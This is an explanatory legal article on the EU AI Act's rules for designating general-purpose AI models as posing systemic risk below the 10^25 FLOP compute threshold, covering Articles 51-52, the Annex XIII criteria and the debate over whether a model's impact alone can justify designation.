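# How the European Commission can designate AI models as posing systemic risk below the compute threshold

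## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the routes into the category

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Some of these are classified as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models for short), and their developers have extra safety duties.

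A model ordinarily enters the stricter category because its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that it belongs there. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also place a model in the category by an individual decision, called a designation, even if its training used far fewer operations.

### Models, providers and training compute

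The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network itself, from a system, which is a product that contains a model, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. The *Article 3* page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, whether anyone can download it or customers can reach it only through a paid interface. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

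The European Commission has supplied a rough measure of "significant generality". According to its summary page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The figure comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and is one hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. Designation below the threshold therefore applies mainly to models whose training compute falls between the two figures. The Commission cannot designate a narrow model, however dangerous, because only a general-purpose AI model can be a systemic-risk model.

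The duties fall on the provider. This is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A company based outside the EU is also a provider once it supplies its model there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further, usually on a smaller and more specific data set) becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

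The Act counts computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one operation. FLOP here means the total number of operations, although chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second without a pause would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips working together would take less than twelve days.

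Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page reproduces one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles and guide their interpretation but create no duties. The recital's total includes pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large data set), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data for training, all of which happen before deployment. The recital does not list the computation that a finished model uses to answer its users.

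### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the "most advanced" general-purpose AI models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that meets it one year can fall short the next without changing. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or which tests to use to record their capabilities.

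Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has a "significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use them. It can also come from negative effects, whether they have already occurred or are "reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, public health, security, safety or society in general. The risk must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread from the model into the products other companies build on it. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as a model lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

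The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, points out in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the definition is somewhat circular. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model counts as having systemic risk because it has high-impact capabilities. In practice, a very capable model can enter the category without anyone proving that it threatens a particular harm. Its provider may try to prove that the model does not pose systemic risks, but the Act treats success as an exception.

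### The two routes in Article 51

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under that text, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. This route does not require a Commission decision. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise.

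Article 51 does not presume that a model below 10^25 FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities. A smaller model that matched the best on the market would in principle already meet point (a), and its provider would have to report it. But Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score, so the provider would have difficulty telling whether its model qualified, and an authority that disagreed with the provider's assessment would have to argue from test results.

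According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition in point (a), or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If those arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

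Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk below the compute threshold if it decides that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The Commission can act ex officio (on its own initiative) or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises its AI Office, the department in charge of general-purpose AI models. In either case, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which range from the model's size to its number of users.

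Point (b) contains no minimum amount of compute. It also shifts the burden to the Commission, which has to assemble the evidence and reach a decision. Until it does, a model that meets only point (b) stays outside the category. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model, so it has the power to do so but no express duty.

### What the classification changes

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties. It must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers of systemic-risk models have four more under Article 55, which RGPD's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy, and the European Commission's summary between them cover:

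- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider has to document the results.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
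- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must give the model adequate cybersecurity protection.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk. Designation can therefore add more obligations for an open-source provider than for a company that sells access to its model, because the open-source provider starts with fewer.

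According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is EUR 15 million for a provider with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The provider must have intentionally or negligently breached the Act's substantive rules, given misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

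Designation adds to the obligations a provider can be fined for breaching, but the maximum fine is the same for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The added obligations are more costly to meet than documentation, which a developer can write after the fact. Testing for dangerous capabilities, mitigating the risks the tests reveal and securing the model against theft all require specialist staff, and much of this work should be done before release.

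### Why the Act has both a number and a discretion

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023.

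An earlier draft of the AI Act, hosted by the software company Algolia, already contains both routes and the 10^25 figure in what was then Article 52a. The main difference is in the Commission's power. Point (b) of the draft refers only to equivalent capabilities or impact, whereas the final version ties the decision to the criteria in Annex XIII.

Recital 111 gives most of the reasoning for individual designation. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, so the legislators knew they were using a proxy that would become outdated. The recital also recognises that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood after its release, once others have begun to work with it. The compute threshold relies on a figure that the developer can calculate before release and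 can't reflect what is learned later, so the Act allows individual designation "to complement this system".

The main advantage of the compute threshold is that providers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross it, without a regulator having to test anything first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the next recital, explains that training a general-purpose AI model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources at the start.

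Designation, by contrast, can take account of what a model does and how many people use it. But it depends on evidence that may exist only after release, and a provider below the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. Using both routes makes sense if the threshold catches most of the important models and designation deals with a few exceptions. The more capability developers can get from each unit of compute, the more the Commission must rely on designation.

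### When the rules began to apply

Chapter V, which contains Articles 51 to 56, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, another unofficial copy. The chapter includes both the providers' duties and the Commission's power to designate models. Article 113 makes an exception for Article 101, on fines, which did not apply until 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Under Article 111(3), providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

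The Commission's investigative powers are in a different chapter from the duties. This caused some confusion in 2025, when many reports said that both started together. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, argued that the powers should not apply in full so early, because Article 113 brings forward only certain parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports that reading by putting the start of enforcement for general-purpose AI models at 2 August 2026. Article 90, on qualified alerts, is in the same chapter as the investigative powers, so on the wording of Article 113 the formal alert procedure began a year after the power to designate.

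Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require providers to take measures against a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that models can be evaluated before release. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

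### The Digital Omnibus and the power to revise the threshold

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 and 52, the Article 55 duties, Articles 90 to 92 (which cover alerts, requests for information and evaluations), the fines in Article 101 or the Annex XIII criteria.

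Some of its other amendments concern the AI Office. The office must now receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budgetary procedure. With some exceptions, it also has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model.

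The Omnibus also carried over the Commission's power to revise this part of the Act by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that needs no new vote on the law itself. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual act within three months, or six if it extends the period.

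In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 2023 compute threshold in the following months. It also reported that experts and national governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission's summary page describes the threshold as under review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that made this review a priority for the year and set aside work on the criteria for designating models as posing systemic risk.

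## What "equivalent capabilities or impact" means

To designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must weigh the Annex XIII criteria and find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a). The Act defines neither "equivalent" nor "impact". The Commission has set aside work on specifying the criteria, so for now both terms have to be interpreted from the Act's wording and the Commission's published explanations.

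### What the Commission must compare the model with

Point (a), in the European Commission's consolidated text, mentions high-impact capabilities and nothing else. It sets out no impact, so half of the phrase in point (b) refers to something that isn't there. Official documents fill the gap in different ways:

- In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities.
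- In its FAQ on those guidelines, the European Commission refers to the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models.
- Recital 111, on the European Commission's website, refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold", meaning those of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The wording in the guidelines is hard to apply because it compares an impact with a capability. The FAQ and the recital both compare like with like, but they set different standards. The compute threshold reflects the technology of late 2023, as Bertuzzi pointed out in April 2026, and a model just above it may be far weaker than the best on the market. An equally capable model below the threshold would then meet the recital's standard but not the one in Article 3(64), which refers to the most advanced models. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot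 replace its definitions, so a cautious Commission would compare the model with the most advanced ones.

The word "equivalent" is also looser than the definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires a model to "match or exceed" the best models. If the two meant the same thing, every model with equivalent capabilities would already fall under point (a), and the word "capabilities" in point (b) would add only a procedure. A looser reading would cover a model with a different mix of abilities that is comparable overall, such as one that has less general knowledge than the best models but is as good at finding software flaws. Recital 111 supports some flexibility by calling for "an overall assessment" of the criteria.

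The opening words of Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, require the Commission to take the annex's criteria into account when determining equivalence. The criteria are not a separate test. A very large training data set or a long list of customers is therefore evidence, and the Commission still has to explain why the evidence shows that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the comparison models.

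### A yardstick that moves

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, adds that the group of systemic-risk models may also change as society adapts to more advanced models. For example, better defences against automated hacking might make a given level of hacking ability less worrying.

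Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and on release it equals the best models on the market. Two years later, the model has not changed, its customers still use it, and it still gives the same help to someone planning a cyberattack. But it is now far behind the most advanced models, so it no longer has high-impact capabilities.

If the Commission did nothing in those two years, it has lost its best ground for designation and would have to rely on the model's impact. If it designated the model soon after release, the designation remains in force, because Article 52 sets no expiry date. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but Article 52(5) requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The arrival of much stronger models would seem to qualify. The Commission may then reassess the model against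 the Annex XIII criteria, but by then the model may have so many users that its impact supports the designation better than its capabilities do.

The compute presumption continues to apply to a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP however outdated the model becomes, because its training compute will never fall. Under Article 52(2), the provider may argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission assesses that argument as things stand at that time. Article 52 contains no procedure for making the argument years later. Two models that were equally capable at release and are equally outdated now can therefore have a different legal status because one took more compute to train.

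Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem". They object that new releases can take older models out of the category even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which count as the most advanced. Their first objection applies mainly to models below 10^25 FLOP, since the presumption keeps larger ones in the category.

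A standard that rises with the most advanced models is defensible for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the best model available, so an outdated one adds little danger. The standard is much harder to defend for harms from ordinary use. If thousands of employers sort job applications with a biased model, it harms applicants even if a more advanced model exists.

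The compute threshold can also change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons to move such a threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it because developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of ability, or raise it if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk or that it burdens too many small developers. Each increase would leave more models outside the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate any of them that it still considered dangerous.

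### Classification by law and classification by decision

Point (a) applies automatically. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a model enters the category, and its provider must comply with the extra duties, as soon as the model meets the condition. This includes a model below the compute threshold that equals the best on the market. On the wording of Article 52(1), the provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission.

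The Commission reads the duty to notify more narrowly. According to two footnotes in the guidelines, a provider must notify only if a model reaches or will reach the compute threshold, or if a model that already has high-impact capabilities undergoes a sufficiently large modification. This reading applies until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks. In the Commission's view, the provider of a highly capable low-compute model therefore does not have to notify, although Article 52(1) has no such limit. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

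Together, these positions would require the provider of such a model to test it, reduce its risks and secure it against theft, but not to tell anyone that it was in the category. The provider could also deny in good faith that the model belonged there, since no official benchmark exists. Designation closes this gap because the Commission issues a dated decision that names the model. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so customers and competitors can learn of the classification.

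The Act provides for two kinds of designation. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model if it becomes aware that the model presents systemic risks and the Commission was not notified of it. The guidelines describe this as a remedy for a provider's breach of its duty to notify, which can also lead to a fine. Designation under Article 52(4) uses the test of equivalent capabilities or impact and does not depend on a breach. If the provider of a low-compute model has no duty to notify, there is no breach to remedy, so the Commission can designate the model only under Article 52(4).

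| How a model enters the category | What puts it there | Who has to make the case | When the extra duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (a), above 10^25 FLOP | The compute presumption | The provider, if it wants to rebut the presumption | When the model meets the condition |
| Point (a), below 10^25 FLOP | Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | The Commission, if the provider disagrees | When the model meets the condition |
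| Designation under Article 52(1) | Point (a), where the provider failed to notify | The Commission | When the model met the condition, which may be long before the decision |
| Designation under Article 52(4) | Equivalent capabilities or impact | The Commission | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |

Above the threshold, the Commission expects a provider contesting the presumption to supply evidence that "manifestly" calls it into question, such as achieved or forecast benchmark results. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Below the threshold, the Commission must make the case, and the Act does not specify how strong its evidence must be.

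In its guidelines, the Commission notes that accepting a provider's rebuttal does not prevent it from designating the same model later under Annex XIII. A later designation would make sense if the model had improved in the meantime, or if the Commission could designate a model for its impact after agreeing that its capabilities were not among the most advanced. Whether the Act allows the latter is disputed.

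### Whether impact alone is enough

The argument for requiring frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models) relies on the Act's definitions:

1. Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", so a designated model must present them.
2. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
3. Under Article 3(64), only capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models are high-impact.
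4. A weaker model therefore cannot present a systemic risk as the Act defines it, and the Commission cannot designate it, however many people use it.

Much of the support for this reading comes from Hacker and colleagues, who argue that a model qualifies under Article 51 only if it exhibits systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic risk but not sufficient. The risk must also be significant and able to spread at scale across the value chain. Otherwise, they reason, any leading model would count as systemically risky, even one that near-perfect guardrails had made harmless.

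The guardrails example conflicts with the European Commission's guidelines, under which safety measures that a provider has taken or plans to take do not exempt its model. The Commission considers that the risk still exists and that the provider must keep managing it. But the broader point, that capabilities alone do not determine whether a model poses systemic risk, has a basis in Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that a model meeting point (a) exceptionally presents no such risk.

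Which risks count as systemic largely depends on the words "specific to", for which Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings. If the type of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only had to involve abilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, nearly everything would qualify, including discrimination by ordinary chatbots. They settle on a middle meaning, under which a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Help with making a biological weapon would count if the most advanced models gave an attacker much more help than other models did. Even a serious harm would not count if it were about equally likely and severe with old and new models.

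They consider this a defect in the law because they think less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. Their example is older image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of real people. They propose that the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which models should have the extra duties.

The opposing argument starts from Article 51(1)(b):

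1. Point (b) requires "capabilities or an impact", and "or" normally introduces an alternative.
2. A model with frontier capabilities already meets point (a). If point (b) required them too, the words "or an impact" would have no effect.
3. The Annex XIII criteria include the numbers of business users and end-users, which measure how widely people use a model and not what it can do.
4. The Commission can therefore designate a model for its impact even if its capabilities are well below the frontier.

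One sentence in Recital 111 supports both sides. Under it, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the sentence begins with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". In Article 3(65), reach is only one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market, and it does not replace the link to high-impact capabilities.

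The Commission has mostly favoured the broader view. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier version of its questions and answers, already accepted that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks, for example by calling other programs and checking its own results. Of these three factors, only reach is clearly independent of capability. Scaffolding adds to what a model can do, and some models below the threshold may be very capable, so the passage gives the broader view only limited support.

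Elsewhere in the later version, the European Commission explains more clearly that a model may pose systemic risks either because it is highly capable or because it significantly affects the internal market "for other reasons". Its announcement at the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes the extra duties as covering "the most advanced" models that may pose systemic risks and does not mention others with an equivalent impact. But a press notice is weak evidence of a legal position, and the Commission may have left out the less common case.

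Letting impact count separately from capabilities also makes sense as policy, because a fault in a heavily used model can do great damage even if the model is not especially capable. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. They also observe that more capable models tend to attract more users, so the two groups will often overlap.

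The broader reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 55, whose central duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a weak but popular model cannot present a systemic risk under Article 3(65), its provider would have a duty to manage risks that, by definition, do not exist. The Commission avoids this problem in its questions and answers by describing systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". It cites Article 3(65) for this description, but the quoted words do not appear in that article.

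On balance, the broader reading of point (b) is better, because the narrower one makes the words "or an impact" redundant. But to accept the broader reading, a court would have to read the definition of systemic risk generously. A designation based only on impact would be the easiest kind for a provider to challenge, and the Commission would have a stronger case if it could also show that the model has some capability close to the frontier.

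### Two invented models

Suppose a company builds a small assistant into a popular messaging app. The company trained the assistant's model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to suggest that the model is general-purpose. It performs about as well as the market leaders did several years ago. The assistant has 50 million users in the EU, roughly one in nine residents.

If frontier capabilities are necessary, the Commission cannot designate this model. Its most likely harms, such as spreading false information or treating some groups of users unfairly, are not significantly greater in the most advanced models, so they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. If impact alone is enough, designation is possible, but the Commission would still have to explain why 50 million people using a weak assistant amounts to an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The case would be stronger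 if many of them relied on it for medical or financial advice than if they used it to suggest replies to friends.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, handles the same situation more simply. Hacker and colleagues explain that a platform or search engine reaches that law's top tier once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced the service is. The AI Act has no equivalent cut-off for models, and its definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues warn that a purely commercial reading of "market" would exclude much of the harm from discrimination or false information. They prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of a properly regulated market, and designating the messaging assistant would probably require that wider reading.

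Suppose another company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the best in the world at programming and biology. The model's only users are 300 research firms that pay for access. Under either reading, the Commission can designate this model because it has the required capabilities. It already falls under point (a), even if the Commission does not expect its provider to notify.

The small number of customers does not prevent this, because "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security are an alternative to reach under Article 3(65). The provider could object that a risk confined to 300 carefully chosen firms cannot spread at scale across the value chain. Under the approach of Hacker and colleagues, the Commission would have to answer that objection. It could reply that the definition only requires that the risk *can* spread, and that some of those firms may build the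 model into their own products. If the provider relied on its strict choice of customers, the Commission could treat that as a safety measure, which is not a reason to keep a model out of the category under its guidelines. It would be harder to prove that the model equals the best models, since its compute creates no presumption and few outsiders have been able to test it.

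## Size, data, compute and modality, tested on a biological model

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The text that the Council of the EU published in 2024 is still current. The Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters in the model
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example as a number of tokens
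- (c) the training compute in FLOP, or a combination of variables that indicate it, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training
- (d) the modalities that the model takes in and produces (such as text to text or text to image), the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each of them, and any particular type of input or output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example
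- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it performs without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
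- (g) the number of registered end-users

Criteria (a) to (d) describe how a developer built the model and what kinds of data it handles. Criterion (e) concerns the model's measured abilities, while (f) and (g) concern its use.

### How the list works

The Commission "shall take into account" all seven criteria, so it cannot skip one that weakens its case. But the annex gives them no weights and sets no minimum number that a model must meet. Only criterion (f) contains a figure. The Commission could designate a model on the strength of one criterion, even if the model is unremarkable on the other six, as long as the overall assessment supported that. In its answer on AI agents, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or tool use, both part of criterion (e), "can be decisive" in a designation.

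The annex also does not specify whether a high value for a factor counts for or against designation. A large number of parameters usually suggests a more capable model. But if two models perform equally well, the smaller one runs on cheaper hardware, which makes it easier to copy and misuse.

It is less clear whether the Commission may rely on anything outside the list. Article 51(1)(b) requires it to decide "having regard to" the criteria, while Article 52(4) uses the stricter phrase "on the basis of", according to the unofficial copy in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*. This matters for models that anyone can download, because the annex does not mention how a provider releases a model. The Commission could try to treat release as part of a model's reach. It could also cite Recital 111, under which the thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities take account of how the model reaches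 the market, according to the text on the European Commission's website.

Most of the evidence for criteria (a) to (d) should already exist. Annex XI requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to cover its number of parameters, input and output modalities, training data, computational resources, training time and energy consumption. Open-source providers may not have this documentation before designation, so the Commission would have to use published figures for their models or request the information.

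### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the small pieces, such as parts of words, into which developers split the data. Together they largely determine training compute, for which the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to correct its errors. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this formula to compare open models. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and processed 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A model from DatologyAI with the same number of parameters processed 1 trillion tokens, so it needed one thirty-sixth of the compute.

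The first three criteria therefore overlap heavily. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, parameters multiplied by tokens cannot exceed about 1.7 × 10^24. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token can therefore have processed at most about 17 trillion tokens. If the Commission cited a large model, a large data set and high compute as three separate reasons for designation, it would be counting much the same fact three times.

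The number of parameters adds the most information beyond training compute for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts of the network and so use only some of their parameters at a time. *UberWeb* lists one, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Training it took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Qwen3-8B took, although Trinity Large has 50 times as many parameters. If it had used all of them for every token, the same formula would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The annex does not specify whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. The Commission would learn more from the total, since the compute figure already reflects the active ones.

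Data quality is the one element of the three criteria that the formula leaves out. Two developers can use the same compute on the same number of tokens and get very different models because one chose better data. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on models trained on proteins, credits better data selection and training methods for efficiency gains in that field. Quality could therefore help explain how a model with modest compute matches larger ones. But the annex gives no unit for quality, and the most convincing evidence of good data is usually the model's strong performance, which criterion (e) already covers.

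The proxies in criterion (c) are for cases where the provider has not published its compute. None is reliable alone, because cost partly depends on what the developer paid for its chips, duration on how many it used, and energy on how efficient they are. They are more informative in combination. A thousand chips with a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days at full speed, or about 10^24 at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

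Outsiders can also estimate compute from a model's design. *ProtModernBERT* does this for ESM2-150M, an older protein model whose developers did not report its training compute. The formula gives about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. A comparison with a similar model of known compute, adjusted for the compute per training step and the number of steps, gives 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The two estimates are close, although the second relies on an assumption about how long training lasted.

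For a model below the threshold, compute mainly shows how far below it is. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is more plausibly equivalent to the models above 10^25 than one trained with 2 × 10^23. Compute estimates can also show that a provider's figure is too low. If the true total exceeds 10^25, the compute presumption applies and the Commission doesn't need to prove equivalence.

### Modality and biological sequences

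A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound. Under criterion (d), the same amount of compute can mean different things in different modalities. According to *ProtModernBERT*, the protein model ProtBERT took 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is a third of the smallest figure in *UberWeb*'s table of language models. A protein model could lead its field with very little compute by the standards of chatbots.

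The criterion therefore refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, but the Act does not set any. The Commission would have to choose the tests and the passing scores in the designation decision, or wait until it resumes its work on the criteria.

The Commission would also have to decide which models to use for comparison. Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced *general-purpose* models. If specialised protein models are not general-purpose, the Commission could not use even the best of them to set the threshold for protein design, and would have to base it on what general-purpose models can do with proteins.

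The annex gives biological sequences as its only example of a specific type of input or output. A biological sequence is the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or a protein, written as a string of letters. The example makes sense because a model that can design sequences poses different risks from one that can only discuss them.

The example of "biological sequences" does not settle whether a model that handles only sequences can be designated. Annex XIII applies "for the purpose of determining that a general-purpose AI model" qualifies, so the model must already be general-purpose. A chatbot that can also read and write protein sequences would fit the wording, so the example has a use even if the Act excludes every specialised biology model.

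### The model must be general-purpose first

In the European Commission's consolidated text, both routes in Article 51 apply only to "a general-purpose AI model". For a specialised scientific model, this condition is harder to meet than any of the seven criteria, and the Commission could not remove it by amending the annex.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the recitals that explain what the definition means by "significant generality". Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if it was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", that is, by learning to predict parts of the data from other parts. That covers many protein models. Recital 99 weighs against counting them as general, since its typical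 examples are large generative models that produce text, audio, images or video.

The test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines combines the 10^23 FLOP figure with the ability to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft set the figure at 10^22 and treated the test as a rebuttable presumption. The final version calls it "an indicative criterion". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's summary, adds that the Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

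The compute figure is much stricter than Recital 98. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines list models for playing chess or modelling the weather and other physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose. Even a model that generates language can fall outside the definition if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as singing lyrics. But the test is only indicative, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

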